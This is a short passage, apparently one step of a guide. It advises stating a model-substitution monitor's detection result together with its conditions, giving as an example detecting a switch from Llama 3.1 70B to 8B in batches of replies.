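8. **State the result with its conditions.** If the tests support it, the company might write: "In batches of 300 replies of 30 to 50 words from one server, the monitor detects a complete switch from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.1 8B 80% of the time, with false alarms in at most 0.1% of batches."
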